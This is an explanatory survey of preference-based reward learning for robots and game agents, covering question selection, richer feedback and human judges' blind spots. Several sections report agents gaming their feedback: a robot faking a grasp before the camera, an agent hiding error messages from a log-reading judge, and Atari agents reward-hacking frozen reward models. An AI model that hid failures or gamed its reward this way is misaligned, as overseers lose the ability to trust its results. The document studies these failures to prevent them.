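An hour is a reasonable amount of time to learn a new skill, but the arm started each task with 20 demonstrations, and a person stayed with it to take over when it went wrong. The result shows that preferences can shorten practice that demonstrations and interventions have already made manageable. It provides little evidence about how long a robot would need with comparisons alone.

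### Choosing a better pair

Each answer carries so little information that it makes sense to ask about the pair that will teach the most. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) did this for a simulated car in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their system keeps many candidate rewards, each a different weighting of features like speed and distance to other cars. Each answer makes some candidates more likely and others less, and the system computes a new pair of trajectories that should rule out as many as possible. It found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories.

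Constructing trajectories also lets the judge compare drives that the car has never attempted, on a screen, before a real car moves. In principle, this eases the exploration problem and saves robot time. However, it requires a good model of how the car responds to its controls and a few features that engineers have chosen in advance. A comparable model and features are hard to get for a task like pouring coffee.

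Choosing questions to rule out the most candidates can also produce useless ones. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that two identical trajectories are a perfect question by that standard. The method looks for pairs on which the candidates, taken together, predict an even split, and a judge who sees the same clip twice will choose each one half the time. They argue that the method worked in practice because the search usually got stuck on some other pair before it found this optimum.

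They recommend maximising information gain instead. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge prefers the first clip if candidate $i$ is the true reward, and let there be $M$ equally likely candidates. The expected information in the answer is

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice with probability $p$. The first term is large when the robot doesn't know what the judge will say. The second is small when the judge, whatever they want, will find the choice easy.

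Suppose the robot has two candidates: the person wants coffee quickly, or the person wants a dry table. For two nearly identical pours, both candidates give $p = 0.5$, so $I = 1 - 1 = 0$. For a fast, messy pour against a slow, clean one, they might give 0.95 and 0.05. The average is still 0.5, so the older method rates the two questions equally, but $I$ is now $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$ bits. If both candidates give 0.95, the question is easy to answer, but the robot learns nothing from it and $I$ is again zero.

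In four simulated tasks, simulated judges gave an average of 2.8–3.5 wrong answers per run with information gain, compared with 5.1–6.0 with the older method. Adding an "about equal" option reduced these averages to 1.1–1.7 with information gain and 2.0–2.8 with the older method.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested 15 real people with a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three cases, and in the two simulations they preferred the resulting behaviour. They had first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, so people without that preparation might be harder to learn from.

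The robot can use the same formula to decide when to stop asking. If a question carries a penalty $c$, in the same units as the information $I$, the robot should stop once $I - c < 0$ for every remaining question. The judge also waits while the robot computes which question is best. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, shortened this wait by choosing questions in batches.

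Choosing pairs carefully works well when there are only a handful of weights to learn. The results are disappointing for large neural networks, because their uncertainty is difficult to estimate. Ibarz and colleagues tried the 2017 method's shortcut of picking pairs on which several networks' predictions differed, but dropped it because it did no better than random choice and slowed training. Each answer also provides at most one bit of information, however the pair is chosen.

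### Longer clips and fuller answers

Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, which were 1–2 seconds long. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same results.

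Longer clips help when a judge can't otherwise tell what the agent is doing, as often happened in the Atari games. But they make it harder to know which moment led to the judge's choice, and the judge still makes only one choice per comparison.

Other formats let the judge say more:

| Answer | Clips to watch | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
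| Full ranking of four | 4 | 4.6 bits |
| Slider with 21 positions between two clips | 2 | 4.4 bits |

Picking the best of four clips gives no more information per clip than judging two separate pairs. A full ranking gives much more, though it takes more thought. Sliders appear to give the most, and Bıyık proves that if people answer without mistakes, the worst-case error after slider answers is never larger than after choices between the same pairs. People don't place sliders that precisely, so the practical gain is smaller than the table shows.

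Rankings can also reveal disagreements between people that pairwise comparisons miss. In Bıyık's example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. Suppose half of the people in one household rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second household, half rank them middle, top, bottom, and the other half rank them in reverse. If the answers are anonymous, comparisons can't tell the households apart, because both households split evenly on every pair of shelves. Rankings can, because nobody in the first household puts the middle shelf first, while half of the second household does.

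Another option is to ask people the reason for their choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features to ordinary comparisons. In simulation, this method learned faster than comparisons alone, and in a study of driving styles, people preferred the driving it produced.

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets judges type the reason for their choice in their own words. A judge might prefer a clip because the robot "moved at a slower pace". The language model GPT-4 matches this reason to a feature from a prepared list, here speed, and records whether the judge approved and whether the value was high or low. Software then finds the slowest stretch of the preferred clip, and the reward model learns both to predict the judge's choice and to score that stretch higher. If the judge complains about something instead, the model learns to score the matching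 stretch lower.

In two simulated control tasks where a program supplied both choices and reasons, an agent learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than from 400 without. Reasons alone were less effective than choices and reasons together. On the task with a simulated running robot, training on both reached a total reward of 2,378, while training on reasons alone reached 635 with 200 answers and 968 with 400.

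Holk and colleagues also recruited people online to judge a simulated robot moving through a corridor among pedestrians. Two groups of 20 people made 400 comparisons each. The policy trained on comparisons with reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained on comparisons alone about 0.6. People gave a reason for 61% of their choices.

This is a sizeable gain per comparison, but typing a sentence takes longer than pressing a key. The study gave both groups the same number of pairs rather than the same amount of time, so it doesn't show that reasons are a better use of an hour than more comparisons. About 12% of the features GPT-4 reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned. The list covered only speed, distance to people and distance to the goal, so a judge's objection to anything else would have been ignored.

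### Fewer answers, but not less practice

Better questions and fuller answers save the judge much more time than they save the robot. An agent that learns its reward from 200 comparisons instead of 400 still has to practise until it can earn that reward. It also still can't learn about a coffee pot it never reaches, unless software constructs the clips that the judge compares.

Giving the agent a rough reward at the start helps with both problems. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) begins with a simple programmed reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a robot task that involved opening a window. PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, performed poorly with so few. The version that started with the programmed reward learned faster and succeeded more often.

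A programmer has to write the rough reward, and a badly chosen one could train the robot toward the wrong behavior from the start. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward above the animation, as a guide, so some of their answers may reflect that number more than what the robot did.

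## What human judges cannot see or get wrong

The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks used by Christiano and colleagues penalise large torques, the turning forces that motors apply at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty before asking people to judge the robots, because people can't see torque in a video. This made the test of the learning method fairer, but it also means that the good results are no evidence that human judges can teach a robot to avoid large torques.

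### What a video hides

On a physical robot, high torque wears out the gears and can damage whatever the robot is holding. In the Maniformer door-opening tests, position control more than tripled the peak force, but the door still opened in most attempts. Someone comparing videos of two successful attempts might see no reason to prefer the gentler one.

Depth is also easy to misjudge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Judges preferred clips that looked like grasps, and putting a hand in the right part of the picture is probably much easier than really grasping the object, so the agent could learn this without any notion of being watched.

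The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem but gives no figures. A second camera at the side of the table should also show the gap between the robot's hand and the object, though judges would then have two views to watch. A longer clip might also help if it showed the robot trying to lift the object.

Another remedy is to tell judges what to assume about things they can't see. In one task, Christiano and colleagues had an agent balance a pendulum that could swing off the side of the screen. They told judges to prefer a visibly upright pendulum to one that was off-screen. Without this rule, a judge who assumed the off-screen pendulum was upright could have taught the agent to leave the screen.

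### How a partial view changes what the agent learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this problem mathematically. Their examples involve software assistants, but the argument also applies to robots. Let $s$ be everything that happens in an attempt, $o$ the part the judge sees, and $G(s)$ what the attempt is really worth to the judge. The judge has to guess the rest. If $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the judge gives to $s$ after seeing $o$, the attempt looks as if it is worth

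$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

In this model, the judge chooses between attempts according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. An ordinary reward model is trained as if the judge had seen everything, so the agent learns to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$.

Suppose the only camera faces the front of the coffee mug. A clean pour is worth 10 points and a spill is worth 0. If the table in front of the mug is dry, the judge believes with probability $q$ that the table behind it is dry too. The robot could learn to pour in three ways:

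- Near side: 80% of pours are clean, and the rest spill in front of the mug, in view of the camera.
- Far side: 60% of pours are clean, and the rest spill behind the mug, out of view.
- Near side with a check: the robot pours from the near side, then lifts the mug away to show the whole table. This takes time and costs 2 points.

| Way of pouring | True average | As it looks to a trusting judge ($q = 1$) | As it looks to a suspicious judge ($q = 0.5$) |
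|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Far side | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Near side with a check | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Pouring from the near side is best, but it doesn't look best to either judge. The trusting judge teaches the robot to spill where the camera can't see. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better to the judge than the best policy does, and the judge overestimates it by more. Here the judge overestimates pouring from the far side by an average of 4 points and pouring from the near side by zero. "Deceptive" refers to the judge's false belief and doesn't imply any intent by the agent.

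The suspicious judge teaches the robot to waste time proving that the table is dry. This is called overjustification, where a policy gets the judge to underestimate it less but is worth less than the best policy. The near-side pour loses 4 points to the judge's suspicion, and the check recovers those points but loses 2 of its own. In this example, no value of $q$ leads to the right choice.

Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the judge, and that there are enough comparisons to learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, the method that GRAPE adapted for robots, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't prevent these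 failures.

They also simulated an agent that installs software while an artificial judge reads only the log. With a trusting judge, the agent learned to hide error messages. When the judge treated a silent log as a sign that nothing had been installed, the agent produced long, unwanted logs instead. The theory predicted where the behaviour would change, except in four settings of the second simulation.

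### Showing the judge more

A camera behind the mug would fix the problem in the coffee example, because the judge would then see the true values. A judge could also rank the ways of pouring correctly by knowing exactly how often each one spills, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

The learning algorithm can instead take the judge's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where the ordinary method had failed, giving the algorithm the artificial judge's exact beliefs. The algorithm found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. With a human judge, researchers would have to estimate what the judge assumes about everything out of view. Small errors in that estimate cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided the judge's answers contain enough information to determine the reward. If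 no clip shows the table behind the mug, comparisons may never reveal how much the judge would mind a spill there.

Software could show force, which another camera can't reveal, as a coloured bar beside the clip. Under position control, the gap between commanded and actual joint positions could give a rough estimate of that force. The judge would still need to know how much force a door hinge can take. It may be simpler to keep a programmed penalty for high torque and let people judge the rest, much as Ding and colleagues combined a programmed task reward with human judgements of style.

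Both the judge and the reward model need the relevant information. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A program with full information about the food's location compared the robot's attempts. When the reward model also received that information, the trained robot succeeded in 97% of attempts. Without it, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model's missing information rather than the robot's.

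### When judges misread or misdirect

People also misjudge things in plain view. In Q\*bert, the player changes the colour of cubes by hopping on them, and human judges found clips of less than two seconds confusing. The reward model that Ibarz and colleagues trained on human judgements did not capture small differences over 25 time steps, such as whether the player had coloured one cube or two, but it matched the game's score well over 1,000 steps. Their agent had also learned from demonstrations, which may be why unclear clips harmed it less than the agent in the 2017 study, which never got past the first level.

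Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, because short clips often don't make the aim clear. Judges could also answer "can't tell", but skipping pairs can do harm if judges do it selectively. When Tien and colleagues' artificial judge skipped every pair in which both attempts were bad, the reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on perfect answers, but it produced a far worse policy.

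In Breakout and Pong, Ibarz and colleagues' judges gave hitting the ball priority over scoring points. This sometimes gave the agent a reason to drop the ball, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted. The judges may have been following instructions. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed them as in the 2017 study, whose guide to Breakout lists hitting the ball before breaking the blocks.

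In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. An agent that avoids every danger won't get far in this game, though someone who cares about the character's survival might not call the penalty a mistake. Judges also made random errors in 5–10% of their answers, which made little difference in most games but did serious damage in this one.

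The judges also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This could trap the agent in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where it repeats a useless behaviour. Suppose a step towards a ladder earns 1 point and a step away earns 0. The agent can then earn more by walking back and forth forever than by climbing. If a step away lost 1 point, the loop would earn nothing, but judges would have to penalise retreats as consistently as they reward progress.

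Hints from judges can sometimes help. In Beamrider, a shooting game, agents trained on human answers beat those trained on a program's answers, probably because the judges rewarded useful intermediate steps. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be due to chance.

A person's ratings may also depend on how good the agent already is. A robot's teacher might praise it for filling a mug halfway on the first day and criticize it for the same result a week later. MacGlashan and colleagues' *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) concerns feedback that depends on the learner's current policy. Ibarz and colleagues cite it for the argument that people are bad at shaping rewards.

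Comparisons should suffer less from changing standards than scores do. If a judge becomes stricter, they rate both clips in a pair lower, and the better one usually stays better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. But comparisons may still change if a judge's priorities do, for example from avoiding spills to speed.

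### Judging the decision or the result

Some apparent mistakes may come from a wrong assumption about what people are judging. The 2017 method scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were.

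Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ of a clip and $\sigma$ for the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The partial-return model is

$$P_{\text{return}}(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^1 - \sum_t r_t^2\Big)$$

The alternative uses regret, the amount the agent lost by not acting as well as possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, then

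$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$$

When chance is involved, the full version adds up $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ over the clip, where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then acts as well as possible. Under this version, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

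One of Knox and colleagues' examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In clip 1, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In clip 2, the car avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. Suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 10:

| | Value at start | Reward in clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1: heading for a crash | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
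| Clip 2: escaping with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that a judge will prefer clip 1 with 73% probability, because nothing bad has happened yet. The regret model predicts that the judge will prefer clip 2 with more than 99.9% probability, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

To test the models, the researchers recruited people online to compare clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep cost \$50, and smaller costs depended on the road. Participants learned these values and drove the van themselves before comparing 40–50 pairs. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

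The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Neither model predicted individual choices well, because the typical probability they assigned to the actual answer was only about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return. Participants took the start and end of a clip into account. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

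The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but with 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often, even though the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. But the experiment used one small grid, and the participants had learned the rewards in advance. Working out the best possible behaviour under every candidate reward would be much harder for a robot, and Knox and colleagues used an approximation even in the grid.

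Partial return also causes problems in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until the mug is full. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the model's predicted choice between two clips of equal length, so the two rewards can't be distinguished from comparisons alone. But the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never filling the mug. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their tasks a fixed length, though they did so to keep from giving the agent hints about the goal.

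Matching the instructions more closely to the formula might help. The 2017 judges were told to consider only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there, which probably pushed them towards judging partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many systems assume partial return even when real people supply the comparisons.

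### Correct answers, wrong reward

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even if every comparison is correct. Tien and colleagues showed this in three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, which would have taken a person about 70 hours at 750 an hour. These are the results after a million steps of training:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
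|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In almost all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres. A sensible reward would include $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. The reward model learned something closer to $-d$. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the mouth, but 15 cm behind it, $-|d|$ is $-15$ and $-d$ is $+15$. The robot therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

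The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot spun at speeds far beyond any in that data. The learned reward wrongly gave this behaviour a score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

This is the same causal confusion as in the policy that braked because the brake light was on. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. As with demonstrations, accuracy on held-out examples does not reveal it. In another of Tien and colleagues' tests, which used imperfect artificial judges, a reward model that was 99.5% accurate led to worse behaviour than one that was 98.5% accurate.

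Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, where the spoon's position was relevant but the model had used it wrongly. The scratching robot improved sharply when the reward model received an extra input indicating whether a scratch had succeeded, but a programmer has to define such an input. Tien and colleagues also penalised the agent for straying from the situations in the training data, but this made performance worse. Asking judges for reasons, as Holk and colleagues did, might help to separate the real cause from a coincidence, although their study didn't test this.

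Showing judges attempts in which the spoon goes behind the head would correct the feeding reward directly, but it is hard to know in advance that these attempts need judging.

### Why the judging has to continue

A trained agent finds many of these missing cases by itself. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used each to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. No game showed a significant improvement over training with a reward model that was still being updated, and the new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

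In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. This is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The frozen reward models had learned from clips of another agent's play, and the new agents found situations those clips didn't cover. Agents can also exploit poorly timed rewards. If the model gives a reward just before the player touches a treasure, an agent could repeatedly approach and retreat without collecting it.

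Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary episodes of this kind when judging continued during training. Once an agent started exploiting a loophole, the behaviour appeared in new clips, the annotator marked it down, and the reward model changed. The annotator in these experiments was usually a program with access to the real score, so a person might have missed some of the loopholes. Still, this is the study's strongest evidence for spreading comparisons throughout training.

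Human judges also respond more slowly than a program. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, people labelled new clips about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps, or 22 hours of play at normal speed. An agent that spends this time exploiting a mistake does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot could break many objects.

New comparisons correct only the mistakes that judges can see. The robot that only appeared to grasp its object was trained with a method that repeatedly collected new comparisons, but judges who mistook its fake grasp for a real one would have kept rewarding it. The white lines helped because they changed what the judges saw.

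### Operators have partial views too

Demonstrations have these problems too. A teleoperator may misjudge depth on a screen, and with most devices can't feel how hard the robot is pressing. But the operator gets some feedback from the task. If the gripper misses a cup, the cup stays on the table when the arm rises, and the operator can try again or discard the recording. A judge who sees only two seconds of the same movement may never learn that the gripper missed.

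Human error also affects the training methods differently. If one recording in fifty contains a spill that the operator didn't notice, an agent trained by behaviour cloning will tend to spill about that often, although distribution shift can make spills more frequent. An agent trained on comparisons searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, so if spilling behind the mug makes pouring easier and the judge never sees it, the agent may learn to do it routinely.

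Judging has an advantage over demonstrating when the person has information the robot lacks. When operators already knew where the hidden block was, their recordings left out the search. A judge can know the block's position without causing this problem, because the robot still has to find the block using its own cameras. The extra cameras and force sensors that help the judge and supply the reward model's input can also be removed from the robot after training.

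## Combining demonstrations, corrections and judgements

A demonstration of a coffee pour shows the robot roughly where to hold the pot and how far to tilt it, but not which parts of the motion mattered to the operator. The operator can convey that by comparing two pours, provided the robot can already produce two worth comparing. This is why Ibarz and colleagues' agents needed demonstrations in the hardest Atari games, where they made no progress from comparisons alone.

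### Two kinds of evidence about one goal

Suppose a robot is considering two candidates for what its owner wants. Under goal A, the table must stay dry. Under goal B, the coffee should arrive quickly and a few drops don't matter. The robot starts by giving each goal a probability of 50%. The owner then demonstrates a slow, careful pour, which is three times as likely from someone with goal A as from someone with goal B. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by the likelihood of the evidence under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

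$$P(A \mid \text{demonstration}) = \frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.75$$

Next, the owner watches two of the robot's attempts and prefers the faster one, which spilled a few drops. Someone with goal A would choose it with probability 0.3, and someone with goal B with probability 0.8:

$$P(A \mid \text{demonstration, comparison}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

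One answer has almost cancelled out the demonstration, whereas a second slow pour would have raised the probability of A to 90%. But the owner may have poured slowly only because the robot's camera picture lagged. In that case, more demonstrations would make the robot more confident of the wrong goal, because the lag affects them all but the calculation treats them as independent evidence. The lag doesn't affect the comparison, although a hidden spill might.

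Corrections fit into the same calculation. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write it for demonstrations $D$, corrections $C$, rankings $Q$ and unknown reward weights $w$:

$$P(w \mid D, C, Q) \propto P(D \mid w)\, P(C \mid w)\, P(Q \mid w)\, P(w)$$

The formula assumes that the three kinds of feedback are independent of one another once the goal is fixed.

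### Demonstrations first, then questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, built a method called DemPref on this calculation. Engineers first choose some features, such as the gripper's height and its distance from an obstacle. The method then works as follows:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. Software uses them to estimate how likely each weighting of the features is.
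3. The robot constructs two trajectories whose comparison should be as informative as possible, given these estimates.
4. The person picks one, the software updates the estimates, and the robot returns to step 3 until another question would cost more than it is worth.

The method treats a demonstration $\xi$ as more likely the better it scores under the person's true weights $w$:

$$P(\xi \mid w) \propto e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}$$

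$R_w(\xi)$ is the demonstration's total reward, and $\beta$ is how much the robot trusts the operator. In most of the experiments, $\beta$ was only 0.02. At that value, a demonstration that scores 10 points higher under one goal than under another counts as evidence of about 1.2 to 1 for the first goal. With $\beta = 0.2$, which the researchers used for a computer-generated demonstration without human error, it would count as 7.4 to 1.

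In simulation, a robot given one demonstration and 10 comparison questions learned the reward as well as it did with no demonstration and 30 questions on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on reaching with an arm. (The first two figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the experiment, in which each simulated person answered 25 questions.) More demonstrations didn't always help, and on the reaching task three worked less well than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

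They also prove that asking questions after the demonstrations gives at least as much information as asking them before. Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever evidence comes first, so order matters only because it affects which questions the robot asks. A robot that has seen the demonstrations can avoid asking about what it has already learned from them.

The proof assumes that the exponential formula describes the person's demonstrations, that the robot chooses questions by information gain, and that the demonstrations would be the same whether they came before or after the questions. The last assumption is doubtful, since someone who has watched a few of the robot's attempts may give a better demonstration. The argument is also stronger for one question than for a series, because the robot chooses each question as if it were the last, which doesn't guarantee the best series. In simulations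 of four tasks, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

The user study compared DemPref with inverse reinforcement learning. Fifteen people taught a physical arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. They gave five demonstrations using a keyboard for inverse reinforcement learning, and one demonstration plus answers to 15 questions for DemPref. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods then taught a simulated robot about equally well.

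The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward and performed the task in a slightly different scene. Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them would choose DemPref for a similar task. Several had struggled with the keyboard controls. Inverse reinforcement learning also tended to put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block was closer to the robot, the arm sometimes didn't move toward the goal.

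But participants did not find DemPref easier to use. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the robot to prepare each question, which adds up to more than 11 minutes over 15 questions. DemPref saved each participant four demonstrations, so each would have had to take nearly three minutes just to make up for the waiting. The study therefore shows that questions can produce a better robot, but it probably doesn't show that they save the teacher time.

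One participant also found it hard to understand the purpose of the questions. The robot in this study chose its questions by the older method rather than by information gain, so the theorem about order doesn't apply to the procedure that participants used.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Judgements of the demonstrations themselves can also help an agent improve on them. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the operator's behaviour is close to the best possible, so it isn't designed to find anything better. If someone ranks several imperfect recordings from worst to best, an agent can infer what makes some better than others and use this to go beyond the best recording.

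Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced this idea as T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). A reward model learns to give higher-ranked recordings higher scores, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the 2017 method used for comparisons. The agent then practises to raise its score. If the recordings show a simulated robot walking two, four and seven metres, the reward model may learn that walking further is better, and the agent may learn to walk twenty metres.

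This works only if the reward model correctly identifies what makes the good recordings better than the bad ones, and if having more of it than the best recording is still desirable. For example, if the recordings show a coffee mug filled to 40%, 60% and 80%, and the ranking favours fuller mugs, the robot may learn to pour until the mug overflows. Adding one recording of an overflowing mug at the bottom of the ranking would fix this, but someone has to anticipate the problem.

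Ranking takes little of the teacher's time, because putting 12 recordings in order gives the reward model 66 pairs to learn from without anyone judging each pair separately. But Yu and colleagues argue that non-experts find demonstrations extremely hard to rank, particularly recordings of only part of a task.

A follow-up, D-REX, doesn't need a person to rank anything (Brown, Goo and Niekum, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, 2019). It trains a policy by behaviour cloning, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. This assumes that noise makes the behaviour worse, which is reasonable if the cloned policy is fairly good. But if the policy tends to get stuck against an obstacle, a random movement might free it, and the ranking would then be backwards.

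Both methods were early work tested in simulation. On a physical robot, the practice after the ranking could easily cost more than recording better demonstrations.

### Improving the robot's proposal

A teacher who can't demonstrate the best way to carry eggs may still be able to improve on the robot's way. In *coactive* feedback, the robot proposes a trajectory and the person returns a slightly better one. Jain, Sharma and colleagues tried this with two kinds of two-armed robot (*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, 2016). People could improve a proposal by choosing a better one from a short list on a screen, or by moving one point on the path. They moved the point by hand on one robot and in a graphical program on the other.

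The robot scores a trajectory $y$ as a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot \phi(y)$. When the person improves $y$ to $\bar{y}$, the weights change by the difference between the two:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \phi(\bar{y}) - \phi(y)$$

Suppose the robot plans to carry an egg carton at an average height of 40 cm above the table, and the person lowers the path to 30 cm. The weight on height falls by 10, so the robot becomes more likely to carry things low. The actual features also include properties of nearby objects, so the robot can learn to be more careful with water near a laptop than near a cereal box.

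Jain and colleagues prove that feedback of this kind is enough. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best possible trajectory that the person's improvement closes. If every improvement closes at least this fraction, the robot's average shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{2C\lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w^*$ is the person's true weights and $C$ limits the size of the features. The limit shrinks with $T$ as fast as it would with perfect demonstrations. But $\alpha$ has a large effect, because an improvement that closes only a tenth of the gap needs a hundred times as many rounds to give the same guarantee as one that closes all of it.

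The coactive algorithm benefits from not mistaking an improvement for a perfect demonstration. The researchers gave the same kind of feedback to a version of an older algorithm that makes this mistake. They scored each algorithm by dividing experts' rating of its top choice by their rating of the best trajectory available. On supermarket checkout tasks, the coactive algorithm averaged 0.89 over the first 20 pieces of feedback, and the older one averaged 0.45. On household tasks, they averaged 0.85 and 0.54.

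In a small user study, five students each trained a robot on ten checkout tasks until they were satisfied with its proposal. Each task took them 5.5 minutes on average, with about three choices from a list and two corrections by hand. They relied more on corrections by hand when the task was difficult. Although they were satisfied, they rated the final trajectories only 3.8 out of 5. They previewed the proposals in a simulator, so the robot didn't have to carry out the bad ones.

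The study didn't time complete demonstrations of the same tasks. Demonstrating by hand can be fast; Vanc and colleagues' participants wrapped a cable in about 24 seconds. Coactive feedback requires less skill than a demonstration, but 5.5 minutes is long enough to record several short demonstrations. The robot also needed data on what every object was and whether it was fragile, sharp or hot, so the method can't directly replace training a policy on camera images.

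Mehta and Losey come closer to a fair comparison with recording more demonstrations. Their method needs no prepared features. Software makes slightly distorted copies of a trajectory the person has demonstrated or corrected, then trains a neural network to score the original above the copies. The network also learns from the person's rankings. An optimisation program then computes the best-scoring trajectory, so the robot doesn't have to practise.

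Fifteen people taught a physical arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup low over a table, keeping away from a person, or scooping and pouring. Each person used four methods, with six interactions per method:

| Method | What the person gave |
|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 rankings |
| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations |
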